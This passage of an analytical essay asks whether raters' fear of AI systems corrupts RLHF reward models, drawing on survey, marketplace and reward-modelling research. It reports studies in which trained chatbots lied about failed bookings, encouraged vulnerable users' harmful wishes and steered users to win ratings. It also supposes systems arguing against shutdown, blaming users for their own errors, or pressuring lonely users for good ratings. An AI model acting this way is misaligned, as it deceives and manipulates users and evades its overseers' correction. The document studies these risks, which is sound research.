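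A developer therefore shouldn't take a low number of ties or skipped comparisons as a sign that raters are unafraid. The eight-point scale described earlier has no neutral point, so fear would have to show in the rating itself. Suppose 1 means that A is much better, 8 means that B is much better, and the rater thinks the system wants an 8. Under Shamaileh's formula, which nobody has fitted to raters, a rater whose true answer is 1 crosses the midpoint only when d exceeds c, while a rater whose true answer is 4, a slight preference for A, crosses it when d exceeds one-seventh of c. Weak preferences would therefore reverse at a much lower d than strong ones. When d is too low to reverse a preference, fear would only make the rater report a weaker preference for A, and that change would disappear when the developer reduced the eight points to A or B.

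Thumbs buttons work differently, because most users press neither one and nobody expects them to explain why. A frightened user loses nothing by doing the same, so fear should show up mainly as missing thumbs-down ratings.

Shamaileh's model treats fear as a calculation about punishment, but fear is also an emotion that can change that calculation. Lauren Young tested this in *The Psychology of State Repression* (2019), an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. She randomly assigned some to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and others to a neutral one. The frightened group was substantially less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in an actual choice. They also became more pessimistic about the risks of dissent and more reluctant to take risks in general.

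The exercise raised the participants' estimates in the inequality for when a rater falsifies, but it did not change what the government could do to anyone. A rater who had just read an alarming story about AI might likewise become more cautious without learning anything about her own risk. But Young's participants lived under a government with a record of violence against its opponents, and it is uncertain whether a rater with no such experience would react as strongly.

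### Buyers, guests and employees

Online marketplaces are a closer comparison to AI rating than dictatorships are. The stakes are small, people give many ratings, and the ratings are meant to guide other people's decisions. Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could give each other positive, neutral or negative feedback. A buyer who complained about a seller risked a complaint in return, which would stay on the buyer's public record.

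Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, examined feedback on eBay and other platforms and found that reciprocity distorted it. They then tested two remedies in laboratory markets. In one, buyers and sellers could not see each other's feedback until both had had a chance to give it. In the other, buyers could also give a separate rating that sellers could not answer. Both remedies made sellers' reputations more accurate and trade more efficient.

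Some unhappy eBay traders stayed silent instead of lying. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found that satisfied traders were more likely to leave feedback than dissatisfied ones. Because eBay didn't penalize traders for staying silent, the overwhelmingly positive record partly reflected missing complaints. Fear of retaliation is only one explanation, since some people dislike giving bad reviews whatever the consequences.

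In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral feedback. To study the effects, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured buyer satisfaction using eBay's detailed seller ratings. These were anonymous, so buyers could give them without fear of retaliation even before the change. The ratings improved after the change, especially for sellers whose ratings had been poor, and sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers. The researchers concluded that sellers treated buyers better once buyers could complain safely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at eBay could account for some of the improvement.

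Better evidence on ratings themselves comes from a randomised experiment on Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compared the usual system with one that hid each review until both sides had submitted theirs. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. It also led people to write more reviews, perhaps because they were curious about what the other side had written.

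The marketplace results suggest that people will distort their ratings to avoid even minor penalties. They also show that changing what the other side can do is an effective remedy. But everyone could see that eBay had removed the button, whereas raters would have to trust a promise about future systems.

Managers have more power over the employees who rate them than eBay sellers have over buyers. *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings* (Antonioni, 1994) compared employees who rated their managers anonymously with employees who had to give their names. Those who gave their names rated their managers higher. Employees were more comfortable with anonymity, while managers preferred to know who had said what.

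We can't attribute the whole gap to fear, because politeness could also produce it, and anonymous raters may be harsher than they would be if they had to defend their opinions. Still, the study is a warning for any company that attaches names to ratings for quality control, because the practice may make careful raters too generous even if it helps catch careless ones.

### Is there always a private preference to hide?

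Critics of Kuran's theory mostly accept that people misreport their views under pressure. Tetlock (1998), in *The ever-shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory*, found Kuran's case for this compelling but doubted that misreporting was widespread enough to show that ordinary people lack the courage democracy needs. Likewise, evidence that some raters misreport their views of an AI they fear would not show that the practice is widespread.

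A more basic difficulty is that people learn what they want partly from others. In Rasmusen's example, a group in a Korean restaurant lets one person order for everyone. They trust that person's judgment more than their own, and nobody has pressured them. A new rater who chooses B because experienced colleagues seem to favour it may also be trusting their judgment over her own, in which case her vote looks like conformity even though she isn't concealing anything.

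Fear may change what people believe as well as what they say. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who lived in communist Poland, retells a Polish joke about a Party meeting where everyone but Comrade Kowalski has given an opinion on American imperialism. Asked whether he has one, Kowalski replies that he does, but he doesn't know if he agrees with it. Przeworski asks what such a man believes. Kowalski may keep his old view and hide it, come to believe what he has to say, or somehow do both. Fear can also become a habit, so that people comply without weighing any risks and no longer notice that they are afraid.

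If Przeworski is right about habit, a rater who has entered B out of fear for years may not switch to A even when she learns that no one can react, though the thought experiment in the first section assumed she would. Her answers would then look like those of someone who sincerely preferred B. Kuran's 1989 model can't represent her, because it takes private preferences as given. He recognised the problem, and in a note to his 1991 article he refers to other work on how falsification distorts public debate and, through it, what people privately want.

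Przeworski also objects that models of autocracy leave out the good things rulers provide. Average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978, and he finds it hard to believe that support for the Communist Party comes only from censorship and propaganda. Likewise, a rater may fear a system and still find it useful, in which case many of her favourable ratings would be sincere. Attributing all of them to fear would be a mistake, as would taking them all at face value.

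His remaining doubt is about thresholds. Most Poles opposed communism, he writes, but they didn't think it could fall while the Soviet army stood behind it, so the number of opponents made little difference until that changed. Similarly, a rater who is convinced that AI systems will become independent whatever anyone votes may enter B because A seems pointless. Promising her anonymity would not change her answer, because she would be answering out of resignation rather than fear.

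Przeworski thinks it impossible to verify what people under an autocracy would have wanted if they had heard other views, because nobody can observe that alternative history. Researchers are in a somewhat better position with raters, because they can randomly assign some of them to a set-up in which no one can trace their answers, and compare the results. The comparison would miss raters whose fear has become a habit and those who don't believe their answers are untraceable. Such disbelief may be common, since Shamaileh cites evidence that many survey respondents think the government is behind the survey.

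## What does fear do to a reward model?

No one has trained a reward model on the choices of frightened raters and compared it with one trained on honest choices. The argument that fear would distort the model rests on arithmetic, theory about learning from biased people, and experiments in which researchers corrupted training data for other reasons.

### How many raters have to give way

Suppose that in the shutdown example, 70% of raters privately prefer answer A, in which the system accepts the decision, and 30% prefer answer B, in which it argues for its own autonomy. All of them assume that the system dislikes A. If the misreporting rate, the share of raters preferring A who report B, is 40%, then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all raters report A and 58% report B. The reward model therefore learns to score B higher, although most raters prefer A.

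The reversal begins when the share of raters reporting A falls to half. If 70% privately prefer A and a fraction m of them misreport, this happens when 0.7 × (1 − m) = 0.5, so m is 2/7, or about 29%. A larger private majority takes more misreporting to overturn. The threshold is about 44% if 90% of raters privately prefer A, and about 9% if 55% do.

| Misreporting rate | Raters who report A | Chance that two raters agree | Learned reward of A minus B |
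|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 58% | +0.85 |
| 29% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 51% | −0.32 |
| 80% | 14% | 76% | −1.82 |

Collecting more data doesn't help. At a misreporting rate of 40%, a sample of 25 raters would still produce a majority for A about one time in five, by chance. A sample of 1,000 would almost never do so, and the developer would be more certain of the wrong result.

High agreement between raters does not rule out misreporting either. If 70% of raters prefer A, two honest raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 40% of those who prefer A report B out of fear, agreement falls to 51%, which looks like an ordinary hard question. If 80% do, only 14% of all raters report A, and agreement rises to 76%. Once the misreporting rate passes 4/7, or about 57%, frightened raters agree more often than honest ones and so look more reliable.

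These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out any raters whose fear of their employer pushes them towards A.

The closest published argument concerns strain rather than fear. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that paid raters working under distressing conditions may come to favour different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional support. If raters make a fraction f of their judgments under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ, however many judgments the developer collects. Raters who share a vendor and a schedule may also make similar errors. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average error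 unchanged but makes it harder to measure.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no rating data to test it. Their arithmetic applies equally to fear, which might also spread through a whole workforce at once, for instance after a news story about an AI agent that retaliated against someone.

### Why comparisons cannot separate preference from fear

The Bradley–Terry formula needs one extra term to describe a frightened rater. The extension is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of reporting A divided by the probability of reporting B. In the standard formula, the log-odds are just the difference in reward, r_A − r_B. With fear, they become:

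log-odds of reporting A = (r_A − r_B) + k × (s_A − s_B)

Here s is how much the rater thinks each answer pleases the system, and k is how much that affects her choice. For a rater with no fear, k is 0. In the shutdown example, a private majority of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85 and a reported share of 42% to −0.32, so fear shifted the log-odds by −1.17. If we set s one unit higher for B than for A, k is 1.17.

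The terms can be regrouped by answer:

log-odds of reporting A = (r_A + k × s_A) − (r_B + k × s_B)

This is the standard formula again, with r + k × s in place of r. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to these choices therefore gets:

fitted reward = true reward + k × pleasingness

The reward model would fit the raters' choices well, because those choices follow exactly the pattern the standard formula predicts. The developer would see no sign of a problem in the fit.

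Researchers have added bias terms to the formula before. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced Factor-BT, a version that accounts for systematic biases among crowd workers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a later version, BARP, in which raters judge a distorted version of each item's score. Fear is harder to handle than a bias with an observable cause, because the developer cannot see how frightened a rater is or what she thinks the system wants.

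We can't tell from comparisons alone how much of the fitted reward is due to fear. If 70% of raters privately preferred A and 40% of those misreported, 42% would report preferring A. We would see the same share if 60% preferred A and 30% of those misreported, or if 42% preferred A and nobody misreported. Likewise, subtracting any guess at k × s from the fitted reward leaves a possible "true reward" that, combined with that guess, predicts exactly the same choices. Asking about more answers doesn't help, because each new answer has its own unknown reward and pleasingness.

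Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour doesn't determine a unique split between what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Choosing the simplest split doesn't solve the problem, since some simple splits are badly wrong. Observers therefore need some assumption about people that they can't get from behaviour alone.

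In the case of fear, the randomised comparison proposed in the previous section can replace much of that assumption. For raters who know that no one can react to their choices, k is 0, so their choices give the true reward. Subtracting it from the reward fitted to the other group leaves k × s. In the shutdown example, 70% of the first group and 42% of the other would report A, and fear's contribution would be the difference in log-odds, −1.17. The experiment can't distinguish a strong fear of slightly displeasing the system from a slight fear of greatly displeasing it, but a developer who wants the true reward needs only the product k × s.

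*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a similar strategy on a different problem. Its reward model estimates an average and a spread for each answer, and comparisons alone can't determine them. Adding two kinds of judgment about single answers, called anchors, makes them identifiable. But a frightened rater can inflate judgments of single answers too, so to correct for fear, the extra data must come from people who aren't afraid.

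If raters doubt the promise of anonymity and lose only half their fear, the comparison measures only that half, and the "true reward" still contains the rest. If they are also less polite or less careful when nobody can trace their answers, the developer will mistake that difference for an effect of fear.

### Which ratings suffer

If fear makes raters more generous by the same amount to every answer a system writes, it doesn't change which of those answers they prefer, because the extra generosity cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if raters compare answers from two systems, know which system wrote each answer, and fear one system more.

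Fear can inflate a chatbot's approval rate, because frightened users can leave out the thumbs down. Suppose that 1,000 conversations would produce 60 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down if users rated honestly, an approval rate of 60%. If half of the 40 dissatisfied users press nothing instead, the rate rises to 75% although the answers are no better. A company that uses approval rates to decide whether to release a new version could then release one that users like less than the old one. This is most likely when the new version is more capable and therefore more intimidating.

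Approval data can also mislead a reward model when users rate some subjects more generously than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a deployed chatbot whose developers trained models to predict users' thumbs up. These models mostly agreed with the ordinary reward model about which versions were better, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was likely to be saying something flattering. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the ratings well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer. If fear made users more generous mainly in conversations about AI regulation, for example, a model trained on their ratings could similarly learn to give those conversations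 high scores.

Fear distorts comparisons when one answer limits the system, criticises it or admits its fault and the other doesn't. For example, a user asks a coding assistant why her files are gone. In one answer the system admits it ran the wrong command, and in the other it blames her settings. A rater who thinks the system resents admitting mistakes has a reason to prefer the excuse.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion about raters who reward agreement with a user's false belief. In their analysis, only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her can give agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections. They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generating 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question. The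 agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Reward models in use can therefore have a preference that no developer would have chosen, although this experiment doesn't show where the preference came from.

In the case of fear, the mixed pairs would be those in which one answer looks more pleasing to the system, and they may be rare. If they make up 1% of a data set, a misreporting rate of 40% on them corrupts 0.28% of all labels. Suppose the reward model then scores the wrong answer higher in every mixed pair. Measured against raters' private preferences, its accuracy on those pairs falls from 70% to 30%, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a general test.

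### What happens when the learner misjudges the rater

An ordinary reward model assumes that raters are honest apart from random mistakes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how bad it is to get such an assumption wrong when learning from demonstrations, where a learner watches what a person does and infers what she wants.

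The first result is pessimistic. No matter how closely the person's behaviour must match the learner's model of her, it is possible to construct a case in which the squared error between the inferred reward and the true one is more than half the largest possible. The case is contrived, though, because the imaginary person departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

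The second result is more hopeful because it implies that better models of people give better rewards. On average, the squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model of it, where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each choice's probability curves as the reward changes. The result requires that curve to bend downwards everywhere, a property called log-concavity. Roughly, an option that becomes less likely as some reward rises must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. Simulations with several human biases and a model of ten people's play in a moon-landing game agreed with this result.

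A rater who follows the extended Bradley–Terry formula meets the condition, because improving A always makes her more likely to choose it. Small fears should then cause small errors. But a rater might dare to choose a good criticism of the system and not a devastating one. If A were the criticism, her chance of choosing B would first fall and then rise as A improved, which log-concavity rules out. The theorem also guarantees little when fear is strong. If a rater misreports 40% of the time, an error proportional to that rate can easily be large enough to reverse a preference.

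Some raters may never consider choosing A, however good it is. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens when a person has fewer options than the learner assumes. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Likewise, a rater who would never risk choosing A has only one option, B, but the reward model is trained on her choice as evidence that she prefers B to A.

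Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes and simulated them in small grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on the mistaken inference. Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. Average regret was 2.06 in the worst class, where the person lacked the best option but had others that the robot didn't know about, and 0.23 in a milder class, where she also lacked the best option but the robot knew all the options she had.

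The frightened rater formally belongs to the milder class, since the reward model includes B among her possible answers. Inference in that class is normally protected because the person has at least two options and picks the better one, so the robot's set of options includes a worse one that she rejected. But a rater whose only safe answer is B has no worse option to reject. She gives the worse of the two answers the reward model compares, so it learns the opposite of what she thinks, as in the worst class.

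Freedman and colleagues also proved that these mistakes cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must give the same answer whichever set of options she has, and the learner must be as likely to assume too few options as too many. Fear breaks both conditions, because it changes the answers of everyone who prefers A but is too afraid to say so, and it only removes options. They suggest that a learner fall back on safe behaviour when someone makes a choice outside the set it assumed. That signal cannot catch this mistake, because the frightened rater chooses B, which was always in that set.

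### Corrupted labels that accuracy tests miss

The best data on how much label corruption a reward model can absorb come from Wu, who also ran the experiment with secretly swapped choices mentioned in the first section. In that experiment, fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, a page asked them to explain their decision but presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Their explanation fitted the swapped answer in 21% of the 200 swaps and the answer they had really chosen in 34.5%. In most of the rest, it was too vague to tell.

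Nobody in this experiment was under threat. But if people hold many of their preferences this loosely, a small amount of fear could reverse them. Some participants gave explanations that fitted their original choice, and these are harder to interpret. Some of these participants may have remembered that choice without noticing the swap, and others may have noticed and not wanted to complain.

Wu then trained reward models on a public data set of about 160,000 human comparisons after swapping the labels on a random share of them. Wu measured the strength of what the models had learned by the reward margin, the average gap between the rewards for the answer raters chose and the one they rejected. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters required swapping 32.6%.

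This barely showed up in accuracy, the usual test, which is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model ranks the two answers as the raters did. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and at 30% it fell by 4.5 points. A developer could lose half the signal and see a drop in accuracy small enough to mistake for ordinary variation.

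Some wrong labels damage a reward model more than others. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest in reward, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Fear would probably reverse more of the close comparisons than the clear ones, because weak preferences reverse first.

However, fear changes votes in one direction, while Wu's swaps were random. In the shutdown example, a misreporting rate of 40% changes 28% of the votes. If the same share of votes changed at random, 59% of raters would still report A, but only 42% do when all the changes go from A to B. Wu's models became less confident as the corruption increased but didn't learn to prefer the wrong answers. Models trained on frightened raters' choices would learn to prefer them on the subjects where fear had reversed the majority.

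Accuracy would be an even worse guide in that case. Wu checked the reward models against labels that nobody had swapped, but a developer would normally check them against labels from the same frightened workforce. At a misreporting rate of 80%, a model that always favours B in the shutdown case matches 86% of those labels. No model could match more than 70% with honest raters, so the developer would mistake the higher accuracy caused by fear for an improvement.

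Wu found statistical tests that detect even 10% corruption, but they require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. Raters in a no-fear condition could provide the clean reference.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies in two ordinary RLHF data sets leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute the inconsistencies to people answering without a settled opinion, not to fear. Removing inconsistent raters would not correct for fear, because a rater who always picks the answer she thinks the system wants is consistent.

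### From a biased score to a changed system

Training turns a modest error in the reward into a larger change in behaviour. During training, developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to give answer A or answer B. With λ at 0.5, it gives A 84% of the time after training on honest ratings and 34% of the time after training on ratings with a misreporting rate of 40%. With λ at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time after training on the honest ratings and 4% of the time after training on the ratings with misreporting. In that last case the system would nearly always argue against being switched off, even though the raters were split 42 to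 58.

Real training only approximates this ideal, but the predicted direction held when Shapira and colleagues tested it with best-of-N sampling. A larger N made agreement with the user's mistake more common when the reward model favoured agreement, and rarer when it favoured correction.

Developers may then collect new ratings of the trained system and repeat the process, creating a loop. A system that claims autonomy more often might frighten raters more, raising k for the next round. This is speculation, and the loop could also stall. Once nearly every answer claims autonomy, the two answers in a comparison are equally pleasing, so fear no longer affects which one raters choose.

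More worryingly, the system might learn to affect the raters themselves. Training favours whatever raises ratings, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that this could include manipulating the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from other AI models playing the users.

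In one setting, users brought personal problems to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers described as few as 2% of the users in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

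In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but still steered users away from booking.

These results make the earlier estimate, that about 0.26% of a general-purpose chatbot's ratings come from users with moderate or severe reliance, less reassuring. If the system can recognise members of a small group, their ratings can change how it treats them without outweighing the majority's. Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group shrank to 2%, though that is still almost eight times the share in the earlier estimate.

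Williams and colleagues tested no real users, and their simulated ones may have been too easy to win over. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users in conversations with chatbots. It found that simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first reply, while human users became only slightly sycophantic. Paid raters are also harder to target, as Williams and colleagues point out, because a system usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The exception is a rater who chats with the system before rating it.

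A system can also acquire a bias through ratings when nobody is afraid or vulnerable. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model that gave better answers when it used the word "AI" than when it didn't. A second AI model, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred the ones that mentioned AI because they were better, and people in a survey showed the same preference. Because the comparisons recorded which answer won but not why, the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word itself. Training then raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

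Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including one towards self-preservation, using best-of-N sampling instead of further training. All nine became more common. The original bias towards the word "AI" no longer grew when they made the biased and unbiased answers equally good. When they mixed the tilted comparisons into ordinary data, a 5% share was enough to produce an effect about as large as in the original experiment.

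A reward model may therefore favour answer B in the shutdown case because its raters were afraid or because B was better written, so a developer who finds this preference can't conclude that the raters were afraid. However, Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training.

Williams and colleagues' models learned to flatter, lie and steer, and Hahm and colleagues' model gave answers that were better in one way but biased in another. Neither experiment shows a model learning to intimidate, and no one has traced the 2026 incidents of pressure on software maintainers to training on ratings.

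Training could teach intimidation only if the system sometimes produced threatening answers and raters scored them above the alternatives. Most people would probably mark down an open threat, and a paid rater who saw one beside a normal answer could choose the normal one. An appeal to the user's dependence seems more likely to succeed. A companion chatbot might mention that poor ratings could lead to its replacement, which would give a lonely user a reason to press thumbs up even after a bad conversation.

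## Can a list experiment reveal what frightened raters prefer?

A developer can't find out whether raters are afraid by asking them directly which answer they prefer. The reply to a direct question reveals the rater's view to whoever reads it, so a rater who chose an answer out of fear would choose it again. Survey researchers have long had the same problem when asking about drug use, racial prejudice and support for dictators. One of their remedies is the list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Nobody appears to have tried it on people who rate AI systems, so the evidence for it comes from surveys of voters and citizens.

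### How a count hides an answer

The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements they agree with.

In the shutdown case, suppose 1,000 raters see four harmless statements and agree with 2.0 of them on average. Another 1,000 see the same four plus "Answer A is better", and agree with 2.7. Raters were assigned to the lists at random, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and the extra 0.7 must come from the fifth statement. An estimated 70% of raters therefore prefer A. But a rater who reported agreeing with three statements has not revealed whether she prefers A, because she might have agreed with three harmless statements, or with two of them and the statement about A.

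This calculation needs two assumptions. Adding the sensitive statement must not change what people answer about the others, and nobody may lie about the count. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, worked out what careless answers do to the estimate. If a share p of each group picks a count at random, and δ is the true share who agree with the sensitive statement, the difference in means becomes:

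δ + p × (1 − 2δ) / 2

With δ at 70% and one rater in ten answering carelessly, the estimate drops only to 68%. Carelessness pulls every estimate towards 50%.

The count does not hide a rater's preference at its extremes. A rater who agrees with all four harmless statements and prefers A would have to report 5, which reveals that preference. If she is afraid, she will report 4 and the estimate will fall. A count of 0 reveals that a rater does not prefer A, but she has no reason to hide that from the system.

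The price of this protection is precision. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.09

The true figure could then easily be anything from 61% to 79%. About 105 raters answering a direct question honestly would give the same margin. The list needs roughly 19 times as many people because half of them never see the sensitive statement, and the harmless statements add noise to the counts of the other half. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and put the typical factor at about 14, which is lower partly because counts in real studies vary a little less. With only 200 raters, the margin would be 28 points. If 55% of raters preferred A, a developer would need more than 6,000 raters to get the margin down to 5 points and show that A had a majority.

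A direct question, however, has a small margin of error around the wrong number, such as the 42% for A at a misreporting rate of 40%. With 2,000 raters, the list experiment would on average come closer to the truth once fear shifted the direct answer by more than about 4 points, which would happen at a misreporting rate of only 6%. Blair and colleagues' general figures, as corrected in an *Errata*, are similar, at 3.9 points with 2,000 respondents and 5.6 with 1,000. Proving that people misreport is harder than estimating what they think. With 1,000 respondents, the bias has to exceed 16 points for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

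### What a gap can mean

In June 2020, 94% of respondents to an online survey in China said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, and 86% said the country's system of government was best. The survey also included list experiments with these statements, in which support for Xi was between 65% and 70% and support for the system was just over 50%. A second survey that November gave almost the same results, and each survey had about 2,000 respondents. On average, direct answers overstated support by 25 to 29 points.

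The researchers found the opposite pattern for fear. Of the people who said directly that they would not protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as their reason. By the list estimate, fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

Earlier list experiments in China had found less falsification, and one in the World Values Survey found none. *Making the List* (2022) reports that people overstated their trust in the central government but that most did trust it. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, put the overstatement at 16 to 22 points.

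The 2020 team gave several explanations for these differences. The World Values Survey list included statements that an official could check, such as attending a sports match every week, and too many respondents agreed with all of the statements or none. In face-to-face surveys, interviewers have also seen people count on their fingers, which can show onlookers which statements they agree with. The team's own survey was online, and its *Appendix* (2023) recommends statements that nobody can verify, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". Robinson and Tannenberg also worked online, but their respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the population. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered.

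The team treated its estimates as upper limits on support, because people who worry about online surveillance might hide their views even when they report only a count. Research in Russia suggests that such estimates can also be too low.

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) measured support for Vladimir Putin with lists of politicians. In January 2015, Russians shown three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and those shown Putin as well said they supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, close to the 86% who said so directly. Between 2020 and 2022, the gap between the two estimates was larger. A naive reading of those results is that Putin was 10 to 20 percentage points less popular than opinion polls suggested.

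The researchers also ran placebo lists, in which the extra name was someone Russians should not be afraid to judge. They used Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba; Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982; and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party presidential candidate. If fear explained the gap for Putin, there should have been little or no gap for these three.

| Survey | Name added | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
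|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022, among other leaders | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022, among other leaders | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |
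| June 2022, among statements | Putin | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| June 2022, among statements | Castro | 54% | 23% | 31 |

The placebo gaps were often as large as Putin's. People apparently undercount items when a list is longer, an error survey researchers call artificial deflation. Carelessness can't explain it, because careless answers would have pulled Grudinin's 30% up towards 50%, but his figure fell to 18%.

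Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. Anyone who thinks fear inflated his ratings has to suppose that Russians were also afraid to admit disliking Castro, yet spoke freely about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just arrested, since his list and direct estimates were about the same. Subtracting Castro's gap between direct and list estimates from Putin's doesn't settle the matter, because in June 2022 it leaves 7 points of possible falsification with the lists of leaders and less than zero with the lists of statements.

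The Chinese gap may include the same error. The checks in the Appendix cover careless and hurried respondents and people who agreed with everything or nothing, but they don't include a placebo list. Deflation on the Russian scale would account for most of the fall in support. It can't explain why the list estimate of fear was so much higher than the direct one, because undercounting would have lowered the list estimate. Carelessness could both lower the estimate of support and raise the estimate of fear. But by An and Liu's formula, about 60% of respondents would have to answer at random to cut support for Xi from 94% to 67%, and about three-quarters to raise fear from 8% to 40%. The team's results also barely changed when it excluded inattentive respondents. So some of the falsification in China is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

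With raters, the harm from deflation would depend on which answer the added statement favors. Suppose 70% of raters privately prefer A, 42% report preferring it, and the list undercounts agreement with the added statement by 20 points. If the statement is "Answer A is better", the list estimate is 50%, close to the reported 42%, and the developer may conclude that fear hardly matters. If it is "Answer B is better", the list estimate is 10% instead of 30%, while 58% report preferring B, and the developer will greatly overestimate the effect of fear.

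Comparing groups avoids some of this trouble, because an undercount that affects every group equally cancels out. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, told some Russians that Putin's ratings were lower than in recent years. Support fell by 6 to 11 points in direct answers. It also fell in a list experiment, which suggests that people had changed their minds. A developer could likewise show some raters a news story about an AI agent that retaliated against someone. If those raters chose B more often than the others in direct answers, but the list estimate was the same for both groups, the story would have changed only what they reported.

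The difficulty is again the number of raters. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points.

### How often lists get it right

Most list experiments can't be checked against a true answer, but Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro studied a vote whose result was known in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. In 2011 Mississippi voted on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. The researchers telephoned 2,655 people who, according to official records, had voted in 19 counties where 65.3% of the votes were against the amendment. When asked directly, only about 30% said they had voted no. Among those who said they had voted either yes or no, the figure was 40%.

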